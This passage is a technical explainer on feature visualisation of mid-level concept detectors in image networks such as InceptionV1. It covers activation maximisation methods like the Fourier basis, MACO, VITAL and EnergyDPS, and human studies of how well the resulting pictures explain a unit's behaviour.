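# Feature visualisation of mid-level concept detectors in convolutional vision networks

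## What is a concept detector in the middle of an image network?

A convolutional neural network is a program that passes the pixels of an image through a series of layers to produce an answer, usually the name of what the image shows. Layers near the pixels respond to edges and patches of colour. The last layer holds one score for each name on a fixed list. Researchers have found parts of the layers in between that respond strongly to recognisable things such as leaves, fur, wheels and water, and they call these parts concept detectors. Many of these concepts are not on the list of names. For example, a network can learn a part that responds to trees even though no image in its training set was labelled "tree".

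Much of the work on such detectors concerns two networks, InceptionV1 and AlexNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) described InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet. It won the classification task of that year's ImageNet challenge, according to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. AlexNet, from 2012, has fewer layers than InceptionV1 but about twelve times as many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

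### From pixels to a block of activations

The basic operation is convolution, which uses a filter, a small grid of weights. The network places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds the products. It then shifts the filter and repeats the calculation with the same weights until it has covered the whole image. Later layers do the same to the output of the layer before them.

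An activation function then acts on each sum. InceptionV1 uses the rectified linear function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. For filter z at position (x, y) the result is

a[x, y, z] = max(0, b_z + Σ w_z[i, j, c] · h[x+i, y+j, c])

where h is the output of the previous layer, i and j run over the filter's small window, c runs over the previous layer's channels, and b_z is a constant. Training sets the weights and the constants by many small adjustments, each of which reduces the network's errors on labelled images. Nobody chooses what a given filter should respond to.

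A max-pooling layer in InceptionV1 moves a 3×3 window across the grid two positions at a time and keeps only the largest value in each window, which halves the grid's height and width. This preserves strong responses but makes their locations less precise.

A layer has hundreds of filters, so its output is a block of numbers with two axes for position and one for channels. For a 224×224-pixel photograph, the layer mixed4b produces a block of 14×14×512, or 100,352 numbers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) treats such a block as a cube that one can cut in different ways. Cutting out one channel gives a unit, which is a single filter's responses over the whole 14×14 grid. Cutting at one position gives an activation vector, the list of all 512 responses at that spot. A single cell is a neuron, meaning one unit at one position.

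If the input is a photograph of an oak in a field, the slice for a unit that responds to leafy texture would be a coarse map with high values over the tree's crown. The activation vector at a position in the crown would list how strongly every filter in the layer responded there, including the leafy one. The literature uses these terms loosely, and many papers write "neuron" for a whole channel. A label such as 4e:55 means unit 55 of mixed4e.

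An activation vector is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and a weighted combination of units is a direction in that space. A concept may match a direction better than it matches any one unit.

### Why deeper neurons respond to larger regions

A neuron in the first layer of InceptionV1 depends on a patch of 7×7 pixels. A neuron one layer up depends on several neighbouring first-layer neurons, each with a patch of its own, so its patch is larger. This region is the neuron's receptive field. Each halving of the grid speeds up the growth, because neighbouring neurons then lie twice as far apart in the image. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived the width r after L layers:

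r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1), summed over l = 1 to L

Here k_l is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer l, and s_l is the stride, the number of positions it moves at a time. In InceptionV1, the first convolution gives a width of 7, and the pooling layer after it adds (3 − 1) × 2 = 4, for a total of 11. Along the widest path through the network, the width reaches 59 pixels at mixed3a, 171 at mixed4a and 235 at mixed4b, which is already wider than the image.

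These widths are upper limits. Pixels near the centre of a receptive field reach the neuron by more paths than pixels at the edge, so they influence it more. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) found that this influence falls off from the centre in a bell-shaped curve, and that the effective receptive field covers only a fraction of the theoretical one.

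In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured the gap between theoretical and actual receptive fields in AlexNet. They took the images that most strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with an 11×11-pixel patch, moving it through about 5,000 positions. A large change in activation showed that the pixels under the patch mattered. They averaged the maps of these changes over images to get the measured receptive field. It was about 18 pixels wide after the first pooling layer, compared with a theoretical 19, and about 70 after the last, compared with a theoretical 195. If a similar ratio held in mixed4b, a neuron there would depend mainly on a region about 85 pixels across, which is large enough to contain the crown of a tree and a little sky.

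### The layers of InceptionV1

After its first few ordinary layers, InceptionV1 consists of nine modules, named mixed3a to mixed5b. Each module runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filter branches and a pooling branch in parallel, then stacks their outputs into one block. In mixed4b these branches contribute 160, 224, 64 and 64 units. Because the branches use different filter sizes, the receptive field varies within a layer. A unit from the 1×1 branch of mixed4b has a receptive field at most 171 pixels wide.

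*Feature Visualization* (2017) is an article about optimising images to strongly activate a chosen unit. Its appendix shows such images for the units of all nine modules and captions a few units in most layers. The table lists the article's captions and remarks beside each layer's size and theoretical receptive field along the widest route.

| Layer | Grid | Units | Receptive field (pixels) | What the catalogue reports |
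|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28×28 | 256 | 59 | Simple textures |
| mixed3b | 28×28 | 480 | 91 | More complex textures, still very local |
| mixed4a | 14×14 | 512 | 171 | Bookshelves, dog eyes, text or rivets, birds |
| mixed4b | 14×14 | 512 | 235 | Architecture, fluffy rope, trees, billiard balls |
| mixed4c | 14×14 | 512 | 299 | Palm trees, wheels, dogs on leashes, houses |
| mixed4d | 14×14 | 528 | 363 | Dog snouts, primates, snake heads, restaurant dishes |
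| mixed4e | 14×14 | 832 | 427 | Turtle shells, ice cream and bread, cat fur, sombreros |
| mixed5a | 7×7 | 832 | 587 | Candles, balls, brass instruments, traffic lights |
| mixed5b | 7×7 | 1,024 | 715 | Mostly collages without a clear subject |

Two of the captioned units respond to plants. The authors describe the mixed4b unit as responding to trees in front of sky and ground, so its picture includes the setting as well as the tree. The mixed4c unit responds to palm trees. The authors recommend mixed4c as the most rewarding layer to explore. From mixed4d on, they report units that respond to several unrelated things, which later work calls polysemantic. In mixed4e, for example, the turtle-shell unit also responds to fretted instruments. By mixed5b, they no longer find that single units match meaningful ideas.

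Nameable units seem easiest to find in the mid-level layers, roughly mixed4a to mixed4e. Bozoukov (2025) reported in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* that in each of these five layers, some related features gather in a single branch.

The catalogue is a useful guide but weak evidence, because its captions record what people saw in optimised pictures of a few hand-picked units. It doesn't report how many of the 512 units in mixed4b produce recognisable pictures. One-word captions also omit detail. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that InceptionV1 has several units for floppy ears, which differ in the droop and length of the ear and in what surrounds it. The caption "Trees" may well hide similar differences.

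### Foliage as an unlabelled ingredient

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the networks discussed here learned from the part of it used in the yearly challenge. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that this part has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 object classes, with one label per image. A few classes are plants or parts of plants, such as daisy, rapeseed, corn, acorn and broccoli, but there is no class for tree, grass or leaf. The organisers allowed no class that contains another, so the list could not include both "plant" and "daisy".

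Leaves nonetheless appear in many of the photographs. A labelled object fills 35.8% of its image on average, and the rest is surroundings. The classification label does not mark which pixels belong to the object, so the network can learn any regularity that helps predict the label. Detecting foliage could help because a toucan or a tree frog is more likely to appear among leaves than indoors. It could also help later layers separate a green lizard from the leaves behind it. Leaves are also part of some labelled objects, such as a head of cabbage.

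*Places* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) describes a database of more than 10 million scene images. Its training subsets are Places205, which has about 2.5 million images in 205 classes, and Places365, which has 365 classes. A scene label names the kind of place a photograph shows, such as bedroom, field or forest. For example, "elevator" is an object label in ImageNet, but in Places it can mean the door, the interior or the lobby, depending on where the observer stands. Some photographs could be labelled either field or forest. A network that has to distinguish the two would benefit from responding separately to trees and to grass, though neither is a label.

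There is evidence that networks develop detectors for things that help them tell their classes apart. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet once on ImageNet's object labels and once on Places205's scene labels, then asked paid workers to name what the images that most activated each unit had in common. The scene network had more units that detected objects than the object network did, although it was never given object labels. The researchers then counted how many scene classes each kind of object was the most useful for identifying. That count correlated at 0.84 with the number of units that detected the object in the last pooling layer, compared with 0.54 for how often the object appeared in photographs. Of the 256 units in that layer, 115 did not detect objects.

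### What "detects plants" can mean

The statement "this unit detects plants" can mean at least three things. One is that the images that activate the unit most strongly show plants. Another is that the unit responds to little else, so a high value is a reliable sign of a plant. The strongest claim is that the network uses the unit as evidence of plants, meaning that a high value raises or lowers responses in later layers in the way the presence of a plant would warrant.

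Suppose a unit responds only to fine green texture. It is not selective for plants, but its 60 strongest dataset examples, the real images that activate it most, are ferns, hedges and lawns, because few other things in photographs are so green and so finely textured. Anyone who saw only those 60 would label the unit "plants". But of the 1,000 images that activate it to at least half its maximum, perhaps 450 show plants, and the rest show pool-table cloth, knitted jumpers and lizard skin. The unit does not respond at all to a beech hedge in its brown winter leaves.

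The network could also use the unit for something different. Suppose the unit's only large weights in the next layer lead to a unit for scaly green skin, which raises the scores for the ImageNet classes "green lizard" and "green snake". The network would then be using the first unit as evidence of reptiles, and erasing it might not change any judgement that involves plants.

Unit 143 in layer mixed4a of InceptionV1 is a mid-level detector for fur. The first image optimised to activate it suggests the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. *Feature Visualization* also generated several different images for the unit. Some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. One of the photographs that activate the unit shows a spoon with a colour and grain similar to fur. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) remark that people arguing about such units often lack words for the difference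 between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object".

A unit's strongest responses can be very misleading about what it detects, as *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) shows. One unit in AlexNet, in the first layer after the convolutional ones, looks like a monarch butterfly detector because 59 of the 60 images that activate it most are monarchs. But the comparison covered 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, and 1,241 of them showed monarchs. A threshold high enough to admit only the top 60 images therefore misses 95% of the monarchs. At the threshold that best separates monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the images above it show something else. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit is not a butterfly detector. They suggest that a unit might reasonably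 be called a detector if, at some threshold, it had more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms.

The 99% figure understates how informative the unit is. The separation score at that threshold, the hit rate minus the share of other images that pass, was 0.82, so at least 82% of monarchs passed and at most 18% of other images did. Other images outnumbered monarchs by about 580 to one, so even a small share of them can outnumber the monarchs that pass. An image that passes is still several times more likely to be a monarch than one picked at random. A unit that fails as a detector in the strict sense can therefore still provide useful evidence, which later layers could combine with other evidence. To study whether they do, Olah and colleagues follow the weights from a unit to the later units that depend on it. If a supposed curve detector feeds units for circles and spirals, that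 supports the label with evidence its top images can't provide.

Each claim needs its own tests, which later sections describe. Optimised images and the strongest dataset examples are evidence of what activates a unit most. To measure selectivity, researchers compare a unit's responses with hand-drawn outlines of plants, or count its misses and false alarms. To test whether the network uses the unit as evidence of plants, they trace its contribution to later scores, or set it to zero and record which answers change.

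## How is a picture made of what a unit responds to?

Activation maximisation adjusts the pixels of one image until a chosen unit responds strongly. The finished image is called a feature visualisation. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, unlike in training, which changes the weights instead of the images. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) compare the technique to neuroscientists' search for preferred stimuli, the inputs that make a brain cell fire most.

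### Following the gradient

The image I starts as random noise. The network processes it and produces the unit's activation, a(I). Backpropagation, the algorithm that supplies the adjustments during training, then gives the derivative of a(I) with respect to every pixel value. This is the rate at which the activation would rise if that value rose slightly. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 such values, and each one moves a small distance in the direction that raises the activation:

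I ← I + η · ∂a(I)/∂I

Here η is the step size. The new image goes through the network, and the cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times. As Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, the search finds only a local maximum, an image that no small change improves, so a very different image might activate the unit more.

The procedure works for any number that the network computes from the image, so it can also make pictures for single neurons, directions, whole layers and classes.

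| Target | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Neuron | a[x, y, z] |
| Unit | Σ a[x, y, z] over all positions x, y |
| Direction v | Σ v[z] · a[x, y, z] over all units z |
| Layer | Σ a[x, y, z]² over all positions and units |
| Class k | The logit of k |

*Feature Visualization* mostly uses the objective for a unit, which sums the unit's activation over every position, so the pattern tends to repeat across the image. The objective for a neuron changes only the pixels inside its receptive field, because the derivative is zero everywhere else. The layer objective, known as DeepDream, strengthens whatever the layer already responds to. Activation atlases use a modified form of the direction objective.

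Where the rectifier sets a unit's activation to zero, the derivative is also zero, so the search has no direction to follow. The software released with *Feature Visualization* therefore maximises the unit's value before the rectifier acts on it.

Maximising a class's logit usually gives better pictures than maximising its probability. The probability of class k is exp(l_k) / Σ exp(l_j), where l_j is the logit of class j, so the search can raise it by lowering the other logits, without adding anything that resembles class k. *Feature Visualization* gives this as the standard explanation, but also suggests that the probability may simply be harder to optimise.

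### Why plain ascent produces noise

This procedure alone produces high-frequency noise rather than leaves or dog faces. Brightness and colour swing sharply from one pixel to the next, and the unit responds strongly to the resulting image.

The noise arises partly because gradients reach the pixels unevenly. InceptionV1's first filter is 7 pixels wide and moves 2 pixels at a time, so along each axis a pixel falls under either three or four placements of the filter. In two dimensions the count is 9, 12 or 16, and it alternates between neighbouring pixels. Pixels under more placements receive gradient from more neurons. Max pooling makes the gradient more uneven because it passes gradient back only to the largest value in each window. *Feature Visualization* shows the checkerboard patterns that such layers leave in the gradient, but reports that how the noise forms is not fully understood.

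Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, tentatively proposed a different cause. In photographs, gradual changes in brightness carry much more energy than fine detail. In their experiment, the five first-layer filters for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five finest. For both kinds to influence the next layer about equally, the weights on the fine filters would have to be larger. Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights, so it would amplify fine detail in the gradient.

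The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them. In both cases many tiny changes add up. Suppose a unit's response were a weighted sum of the 150,528 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, with weights of average size 0.01. Shifting each value by 0.01, up or down to match the sign of its weight, would raise the response by about 15, and hardly anyone would notice the change. Photographs almost never contain so many coordinated shifts, so ordinary training does little to remove the sensitivity to them.

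### Keeping the search near ordinary images

Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent introduced activation maximisation in 2009, with very little restraint on the image. Much of the later work consists of ways to restrain it, which researchers call regularisation. In 2013 Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman obtained faintly recognisable pictures for the final layers of a convolutional network by penalising large pixel values. The general form is to maximise

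a(I) − λ · R(I)

where R measures some undesirable property of the image and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Frequency penalties act on fine detail. Mahendran and Vedaldi used total variation, which measures the differences between neighbouring pixels. Yosinski and colleagues instead altered the image after every step:

I ← r(I + η · ∂a(I)/∂I)

where r might blur the image slightly or shrink all its values. They also tried setting pixels to zero if their values, or their contributions to the activation, were small. After testing 300 random combinations of settings they kept four. The combination behind most of their pictures shrank the values by 0.01% at each step, blurred the image every fourth step and set no pixels to zero.

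Blurring also removes detail that belongs in the picture. A strong blur would erase the sharp edges needed to activate a unit that responds to pine needles or leaf veins. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, reduces the problem a little.

In 2015 Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka introduced jitter, which shifts the image by a small random amount before each step. Other researchers added random scaling and rotation. The resulting image must then activate the unit on average across many slightly shifted, scaled or rotated versions. Noise that depends on exactly how the pixels line up with the filters loses much of its effect when the image moves by one pixel, whereas a leaf still activates a unit that detects leaves.

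A learned prior is a model of what real images look like. In a 2016 version by Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, a generator network G turns a list of numbers c into a realistic image. The search changes c instead of the pixels to maximise the unit's activation, a(G(c)), so every candidate looks roughly like a photograph. These were the most photorealistic feature visualisations available in 2017, but a viewer cannot easily tell what came from the unit and what came from the generator. For example, a generator that usually draws leaves with branches and sky may draw all three for a unit that responds only to leaves.

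### Searching among waves instead of pixels

The largest technical contribution of *Feature Visualization* was probably a change in how the program stores the image during the search. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The Fourier transform F finds the waves in an image, and its inverse rebuilds the image from them. The program stores a coefficient u for each wave and calculates the pixels as

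I = F⁻¹(s · u)

The scale s is roughly 1/f for a wave of frequency f. The amplitude of waves in photographs also falls as about 1/f, so a typical photograph has coefficients of similar size at all frequencies.

The search now follows the gradient with respect to u, which contains a factor of s by the chain rule. Converting the step back into pixels multiplies it by s again, so a step of plain gradient ascent changes each wave in proportion to s². For the same gradient in the image, a wave ten times finer than another changes a hundred times more slowly.

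The objective stays the same in the new coordinates. The program can still represent any image, and an image activates the unit equally however the program stores it, so every local maximum is still a local maximum. But the new coordinates change which direction is steepest, because a step of a given size in them changes the image more in some directions than in others. This can change which maximum the search reaches.

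Mathematicians call the Fourier method preconditioning. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that it had not yet reached a maximum. But the Fourier images seemed to contain less high-frequency noise even with all other regularisers turned off.

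Colours need a similar correction, because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together. The program measures their correlations in the training images as a 3×3 matrix C, then uses Cholesky decomposition to find a matrix L for which L·Lᵀ = C. It stores three uncorrelated values and multiplies them by L to get red, green and blue. Changes in overall brightness, which are common in photographs, then happen faster than jumps between vivid colours.

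Most of the article's pictures come from the same recipe. The program takes 2,560 steps in the colour-decorrelated Fourier basis, using an optimiser called Adam at a learning rate of 0.05. Adam adapts the step for each coefficient to its recent gradients, which evens out the steps and weakens the preference for broad waves from about s² to about s. At every step the program transforms the image as follows:

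1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

Researchers still use versions of this recipe. Zhu and Cangelosi ran 1,000 steps in the Fourier basis on several newer networks. In the small convolutional network MobileNet, they saw edges and fine textures in the early layers, honeycombs and grids in the middle layers, and fur, eyes and plant-like structures in the later layers. They judged all of this by eye. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) describes 2,048 Adam steps with a similar frequency scale. Its targets are features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that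 rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses direct ascent synthesis to get a related effect without Fourier transforms. This technique stores components at several resolutions, enlarges them all to full size and adds them to a grey background. Changing one value in a coarse component changes a whole block of pixels, so broad shapes can form in a few steps.

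### Several pictures of one unit

A single optimised image may show only one of the things that activate a unit. Starting again from different noise doesn't help much. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) reports that Erhan and colleagues usually got the same picture from different random starts.

Their own method starts each search from a blurry average of photographs. For a unit inside a variant of AlexNet, they collected the 1,000 images or patches that activated it most, grouped them by their activation vectors, and averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each group. For the class "bell pepper", they used the class's training images instead and got separate pictures of red peppers, yellow peppers and green peppers on the plant. The pictures for units in the first two layers showed no noticeable variety. From the third layer on, they differed in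 rotation, pose and colour, and in higher layers they showed very different types of object.

*Feature Visualization* gets variety without photographs. The program optimises several images at once and rewards differences between them. For each image it calculates a Gram matrix from the activations of a layer:

G[i, j] = Σ a[x, y, i] · a[x, y, j], summed over all positions x, y

An entry is large if units i and j respond strongly in the same places. The program then writes out each matrix as one long vector, vec(G), and compares every pair of images p and q:

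D = − Σ_p Σ_(q≠p) [vec(G_p) · vec(G_q)] / [‖vec(G_p)‖ · ‖vec(G_q)‖]

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 when the same units respond together in the same proportions, and it falls as the images diverge. The search maximises this diversity term D together with the activations.

The diversity term corrected the first impression of the fur unit, mixed4a unit 143, which had looked like a dog-head detector but responds to fur texture. It produced pictures without eyes and another with edges that curved upwards, whereas the plain procedure had drawn only downward curves, as on the top of a head.

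The diversity term can also reveal that a unit responds to different objects. The pictures for unit 9 in mixed5a showed several kinds of ball, and those for unit 55 in mixed4e showed cats, foxes and cars. However, the term can also add unrelated things to a picture, and *Feature Visualization* gives eyes as an example. Eyes in one picture of a set may be an artefact. If a picture without eyes still activates the unit strongly, the unit does not require them.

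### Leaf shape, green colour or fine texture?

Suppose the first optimised picture for a unit shows small, pointed green leaves packed closely together. The unit might respond to the outline of a leaf, to green, or to any fine, dense texture. Optimising a diverse set of pictures could help to distinguish these possibilities. A brown picture with a similar activation would show that the unit does not depend on green, and a finely mottled green surface with a similar activation would show that it does not depend on leaf outlines.

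The Gram matrix adds up responses over all positions, so it contains no information about where they occurred. Moving the leaves in a picture barely changes it. The diversity term therefore pushes the pictures to differ more in colour and texture than in how leaves are arranged along a stem. If every picture in a set has the same arrangement, that is weak evidence that the unit requires it.

Restricting the search is a more direct test. A researcher can force red, green and blue to be equal, which removes colour, or remove all waves above a certain frequency, which removes fine texture. They can also disrupt shape by cutting the finished picture into small squares and shuffling them, though this adds false edges where the squares meet. Suppose the unit reaches an activation of 10 without restrictions, 9 in greyscale, 8 after shuffling and 2 without fine texture. The unit would then depend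 mainly on fine texture, and "foliage" would be a poor name for it.

If greyscale also reduced the activation to 2, the unit would appear to respond strongly only when green and fine texture occur together. A plain green image should then activate it only weakly. The researcher would have to return to photographs to check whether such a unit is selective for plants.

### What photographs show that optimisation does not

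The strongest dataset examples for a foliage unit would probably contain branches, sky and perhaps a bird, because these often appear with leaves. The photographs alone do not show which of these the unit responds to. An optimised image starts without any of them, and the search adds what raises the activation. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation can therefore separate the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them. If sky appears in the optimised image, as it does for the tree unit in mixed4b, this is some evidence that the unit responds to the sky as well as the tree.

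The main object is not perfectly separated from the rest of the image, because nearly every pixel has some effect on the activation. Yosinski and colleagues observed that areas away from the object also drift towards patterns that raise the activation slightly, so they tried setting unimportant pixels to zero.

Optimised images can reveal responses that don't appear in the photographs that activate a unit most. One unit in the last convolutional layer of Yosinski and colleagues' network seemed to detect dog faces, and its top nine photographs contained no flowers. But it also responded to flowers on a blanket, and its optimised images partly showed this. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) reports a more extreme case from a network that generates images. The dataset examples for one sparse-autoencoder feature had no visible theme, but its optimised images consistently had diagonal compositions.

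Photographs can show a unit's whole range of activations, including images that activate it to half its maximum or hardly at all, while optimisation normally shows only the extreme. That extreme can lie far outside the range that the unit's usual inputs produce. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimised an input for a model that predicts brain activity, and the result activated the model's face area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did. For a foliage unit, a comparable image might contain denser and more regular leaves than any real hedge, and it would reveal little about how the unit responds to a single leaf on a path.

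### Deeper networks and magnitude-constrained optimisation

The 2017 recipe works less well on newer and deeper networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues used the Fourier method to make class pictures from a vision transformer, a newer type of network that does not rely on convolution. The pictures had much more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs. The researchers did not see this in older networks such as VGG, and they suggest that scaling down fine waves is not enough in very deep networks.

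Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave. A Fourier coefficient has a magnitude r, which sets how strong the wave is, and a phase φ, which sets where its peaks fall. MACO sets r to the average magnitude over a set of natural images, such as ImageNet, and searches only over φ:

φ* = argmax over φ of the average, over random transformations τ, of a(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))))

MACO changes only the phase of an image's frequencies during the search. It can still produce recognisable objects because people recognise objects mainly from phase. It needs only 256 steps and two transformations, random cropping and added noise. It also averages the size of each pixel's gradient over the search and uses the result to make the least important regions transparent.

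Unlike the 2017 change of coordinates, which still allowed every image, MACO excludes any image with unusual magnitudes. That could be a disadvantage for a unit that responds to fine foliage, because dense leaves may contain more fine detail than the average photograph. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may need to depart from the natural spectrum.

The MACO paper compares methods using 500 class pictures from each of three networks. It measures how close the pictures are to real photographs of the class, using two distances between activations inside a network, and tests whether six other classifiers recognise the class. For pictures made from ResNetV2, a deep convolutional network, these classifiers recognised the class in 82% to 97% of MACO's pictures and 20% to 64% of the Fourier method's. MACO's pictures were also closer to real photographs, though one of the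 two distances was only slightly lower, at 313 compared with 318. A study with 174 people also favoured MACO. All these results concern output classes, so they are only indirect evidence about mid-level units.

More natural pictures did not activate the target more strongly. When MACO was run without cropping and noise, its pictures' average logit on one network rose from about 5 to 12, while their distance from real photographs grew by about half.

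Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, tested whether MACO's pictures preserve what a network used for a decision. They found the six units that contributed most to a prediction, made one picture that activated all six and gave it back to the network. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, assigned the original class to 92% of these pictures. A vision transformer did so for only 11%, but for 99% when the researchers used features from a sparse autoencoder instead of single units.

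### Matching real images instead of maximising

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes an image whose activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real images, instead of maximising the unit's activation. For a unit inside the network, the real images are the patches that activate it most. If a channel responds strongly in only a few places in those patches, an optimised image that repeats the same leaf fifty times will not match.

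The program compares the two distributions by rank. Suppose a channel has the values 3, 0 and 5 in the optimised image and 1, 8 and 2 in a real one. The lowest value, 0, gets the lowest real value, 1, as its target. Likewise, the target for 3 is 2 and the target for 5 is 8. The program then changes the pixels to reduce the squared differences, which are 1, 1 and 9.

Matching photographs brings back the problem of things that merely appear together. The researchers give the example of a unit for a bird's beak, where the patches that activate it most strongly may often include grass. They therefore multiply each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the target unit, so the grass has little effect. The result depends on how accurate that estimate is.

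Görgün and colleagues used CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to classify each picture. For ResNet-50, CLIP's top prediction was correct for 67% of VITAL's pictures and 13% of MACO's, compared with 69% of real photographs. VITAL also scored better than MACO for units inside the network in a study with 58 people. Part of the gain in realism is expected because VITAL uses real images as its target. VITAL takes two to three minutes to generate a picture for an inner unit.

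Other recent methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model generate images that activate the target. A language model fills blanks in a sentence, the diffusion model generates an image from that sentence, and gradients from the target flow back through both models to adjust the words. In a test on 30 classes, on average 75% of images activated the intended class, compared with 65% when the prompt was just the class name. Almost all the improvement came from classes for which the network relied on incidental features such as the background. The search takes about ten minutes per class.

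In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that a prompt can only describe what words can express, and many mid-level units have no good name. They also criticise ordinary activation maximisation for seeking a single peak. In a high-dimensional space, the most probable point can be very unlike a typical one. For example, the most probable pattern of random pixel noise is a uniform grey, which almost never occurs.

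Their method, EnergyDPS, draws samples from a distribution that favours images with high activation:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

Here x is an image, p(x) is its probability under a diffusion model, s(x) is the activation of the target feature, and β sets how much the activation counts. With β at 0, the formula gives ordinary images. With β at 1, an image whose activation is 2 higher than another's becomes about seven times as likely relative to that image. The program needs no text input. At each stage of removing noise, it predicts the finished image, measures the activation and nudges the image in the direction that would raise the activation.

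The researchers tested EnergyDPS on 100 features from an inner layer of the vision network DINOv3, so their results are more relevant to mid-level detectors than scores for class pictures. They adjusted each method to reach a similar activation, so that none could gain realism by activating the feature less. EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for an earlier prompt-based method. On a second measure it was almost level with the prompt-based method, and blinded raters found its pictures the clearest. It is slower than direct optimisation and uses more memory.

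A clear, high-quality picture may contain more than the feature requires. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a diffusion model may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. For example, if a unit responds to a fine green mesh, a diffusion model may turn the mesh into a fern. The picture would be clear and activate the unit strongly, but it would wrongly suggest that the unit detects ferns.

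## Do these pictures tell people what a unit does?

Even when a feature visualisation is sharp and easy to name, a viewer may be unable to predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph. Since 2020, several groups have measured how well people make these predictions by showing them images that activate a unit, then asking how it will respond to new images.

### Choosing between two photographs

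Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such experiment on units inside a network. They used InceptionV1 and made the optimised images with the 2017 method. In each trial, a participant saw two ImageNet photographs, one that activated a unit very strongly and one very weakly, alongside nine reference images that strongly activate the unit and nine that activate it least. The participant picked the photograph that seemed to activate the unit more, rated their confidence and then learned the answer.

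Ten people took part in the main experiment. They chose correctly in 82% of trials when the references were optimised images and in 92% when the references were photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and people who saw no references did little better. With photographs, people also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and were more often sure of their correct answers. If people guessed whenever they didn't recognise the answer, they recognised it in 64% of trials with optimised images and 84% with photographs.

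The optimised images were informative, but less so than the photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. In a second experiment, with 23 people, the researchers varied how many reference images participants saw.

| References | Optimised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

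People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who did not. Participants did only slightly better on units that researchers had hand-picked as easy to interpret than on random ones, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This weakens the suspicion that published pictures look meaningful only because researchers publish the best units.

However, researchers also choose the recipe. In a commentary, the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that researchers kept the adjustments that made pictures easier to understand. Most of those adjustments suppress fine patterns to which the units respond strongly, so a recipe chosen this way may show only the most intelligible part of what a unit does. The project concludes that such pictures are useful for exploring a network but can't confirm that its units have learned concepts that people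 understand.

Photographs might have an unfair advantage as references because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how units behave on natural images, and that advocates of optimised images had presented independence from natural images as a strength. This seems a fair answer for anyone who wants to know what a unit does in use.

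A more serious limitation is that the two photographs came from opposite extremes. For a foliage unit, the choice might be between a fern and a white teapot. A participant would choose correctly whether they had concluded that the unit responds to leaves or only that it responds to green. Participants' success often surprised the researchers, who could not explain it.

### Covering part of a photograph

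Advocates of optimised images argue that these images separate what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies it. If so, viewers should be able to use them to predict how hiding part of a photograph changes the response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this with 323 crowdworkers and more than 12,000 trials in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021).

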